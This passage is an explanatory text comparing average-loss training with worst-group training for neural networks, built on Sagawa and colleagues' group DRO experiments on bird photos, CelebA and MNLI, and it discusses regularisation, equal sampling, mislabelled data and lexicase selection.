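Worst-group training takes less computing and has shown much larger effects, but it requires the developer to know which groups matter. If group g makes up a share p of the training cases and has average loss L, ordinary training looks for weights θ that achieve

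min over θ of Σ p_g L_g(θ).

Worst-group training instead looks for

min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ).

Suppose 900 of 1,000 cases belong to a common group and 100 to a rare one, and three networks have these losses:

| Network | Common group | Rare group | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.20 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.066 | 0.21 |

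Networks 1 and 2 have the same average loss, but network 2 has a clearly lower worst-group loss. Its worst-group loss is also lower than network 3's, though only by 0.01. In the A, B and C example, strict lexicase selection never chooses B. Selecting on worst-group loss would choose B if each case were its own group, because B's worst error is 1, while A and C each have a worst error of 3.

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, use groups to stop networks from relying on known shortcuts. They sorted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds into four groups by type of bird and background, land or water. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, had 56 of the 4,795 training pictures. They also used the celebrity photographs in CelebA, where few of the blond people are men, and the sentence pairs in MNLI, where words such as "never" often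 signal a contradiction.

During training, the method gives each group a weight and repeatedly increases the weights of groups with high loss. It then scales each case's gradient by its group's weight. This adds less than 5% to the running time. Once in use, the network does not need group labels.

At first the method made little difference. Large networks can fit every training case almost perfectly, which leaves both the average loss and the worst-group loss near zero, so switching from one to the other barely changes training. With standard settings, both kinds of training reached at least 99% accuracy on every training group. On new celebrity photographs, both scored 94.7% or 94.8% on average but 41.1% on the worst group. The networks had fitted the rare training cases without learning to classify similar new ones reliably.

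Worst-group training needs added regularisation, meaning limits that stop a network from fitting the training data perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues either stopped training early or greatly increased the penalty on large weights, by a factor of 10,000 for the bird pictures. The network could then no longer fit every training example, and the training objective determined which ones it fit poorly. With the larger penalty, ordinary training's accuracy on the worst group of birds fell to 35.7% on the training pictures and was 21.3% on new ones. Worst-group training with the same penalty reached 97.5% and 84.6%. Regularisation alone therefore harmed the rare group, and it helped only when combined with the new objective.

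A simpler remedy is to sample every group equally often. The researchers compared this with the other methods after tuning each one. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, with average accuracy in brackets:

| Data | Ordinary training | Equal sampling | Worst-group training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 63.7% (97.0%) | 88.0% (95.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| CelebA | 47.8% (94.9%) | 83.3% (92.9%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
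| MNLI | 66.4% (82.8%) | 64.8% (81.2%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |

Equal sampling did nearly as well on the photographs but failed on MNLI, apparently because the network fitted the rare group too closely at the expense of others. Sagawa and colleagues prove that when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), some fixed set of weights on the cases gives the same solution as minimising the worst loss. Neural networks do not have convex losses, and they construct an example in which no fixed weights work.

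Worst-group training lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. A developer who considered only networks within half a point of the best average would have rejected all three networks trained this way, even though their worst-group accuracy was 11 to 41 points higher.

The method also needs group labels. Sagawa and colleagues report that it can still work when the groups are imperfect, but a developer who has not noticed a shortcut cannot define groups around it. Later methods are designed to train without group labels, but often still use some for tuning. In Lee and colleagues' CelebA tests, the best score among the methods compared with DivDis halved without these tuning labels.

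### The case for averaging

An average weights each kind of case by how often it occurs. If the test cases resemble future use and each unit of loss is equally harmful, the network with the lowest expected average loss will do the least total harm. In the two-group example, network 3 would have a total loss of 66 over 1,000 future cases, while network 2 would have 200. Worst-group training would still select network 2, although its loss is 0.15 higher on every common case and only 0.01 lower on every rare one. Network 2 would have the lower total loss only if the rare group grew from 10% to more than about 94% of cases.

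Worst-group training makes more sense when the developer does not know the future mix of groups. A weighted average of group losses can never exceed the largest of them, so the worst-group loss is an upper limit on the average loss for any mix of the same groups. But protecting against extreme mixes that are unlikely can make the model worse on the likely ones. Sagawa and colleagues warn that guarding against too wide a range of possible changes produces overly pessimistic models suited to implausible conditions. They use a few groups based on known shortcuts partly to avoid this.

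Averaging also limits the influence of a wrong label. In the bird data, one mislabelled picture makes up 0.02% of the training set but 1.8% of the smallest group. If that group has the highest loss, the error affects the worst-group loss about 86 times as much as it affects the average loss. Wrong labels can also mislead lexicase selection. Suppose two candidates differ on only 40 cases. The first is right on 30 correctly labelled cases that the second gets wrong, and the second matches the labels on ten mislabelled cases where the first does not. The first has the better average, but lexicase selection chooses the second a quarter of the time.

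Some of the remedies bring averaging back. Geiger and colleagues report that using batches, which are scored by averaging over a few cases, made lexicase selection more robust to data errors in one type of rule-learning system. Averaging keeps a few bad labels from deciding a comparison between candidates, but it doesn't keep a network from learning them, since a large network trained to zero average loss fits the wrong labels too.

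Every alternative to the average also favours some cases over others. Worst-group training protects the groups that the developer defines, so dividing the celebrity photographs by age instead of gender and hair colour could produce a different network. Lexicase selection gives more weight to repeated cases, because each copy makes a case more likely to come first. If case 1 in the A, B and C example appeared ten times, A's chance of winning would rise from 50% to 85%.

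The average also reflects choices, because its weights depend on which cases someone collected and its result depends on the loss. A, B and C tie if we add up their errors, but if we square the errors first, the totals are 13, 5 and 13, and B has the lowest. A developer who knows that some cases will become more common, or that some mistakes are more serious, can set the weights to reflect this. Other people can then see the developer's priorities and dispute them.
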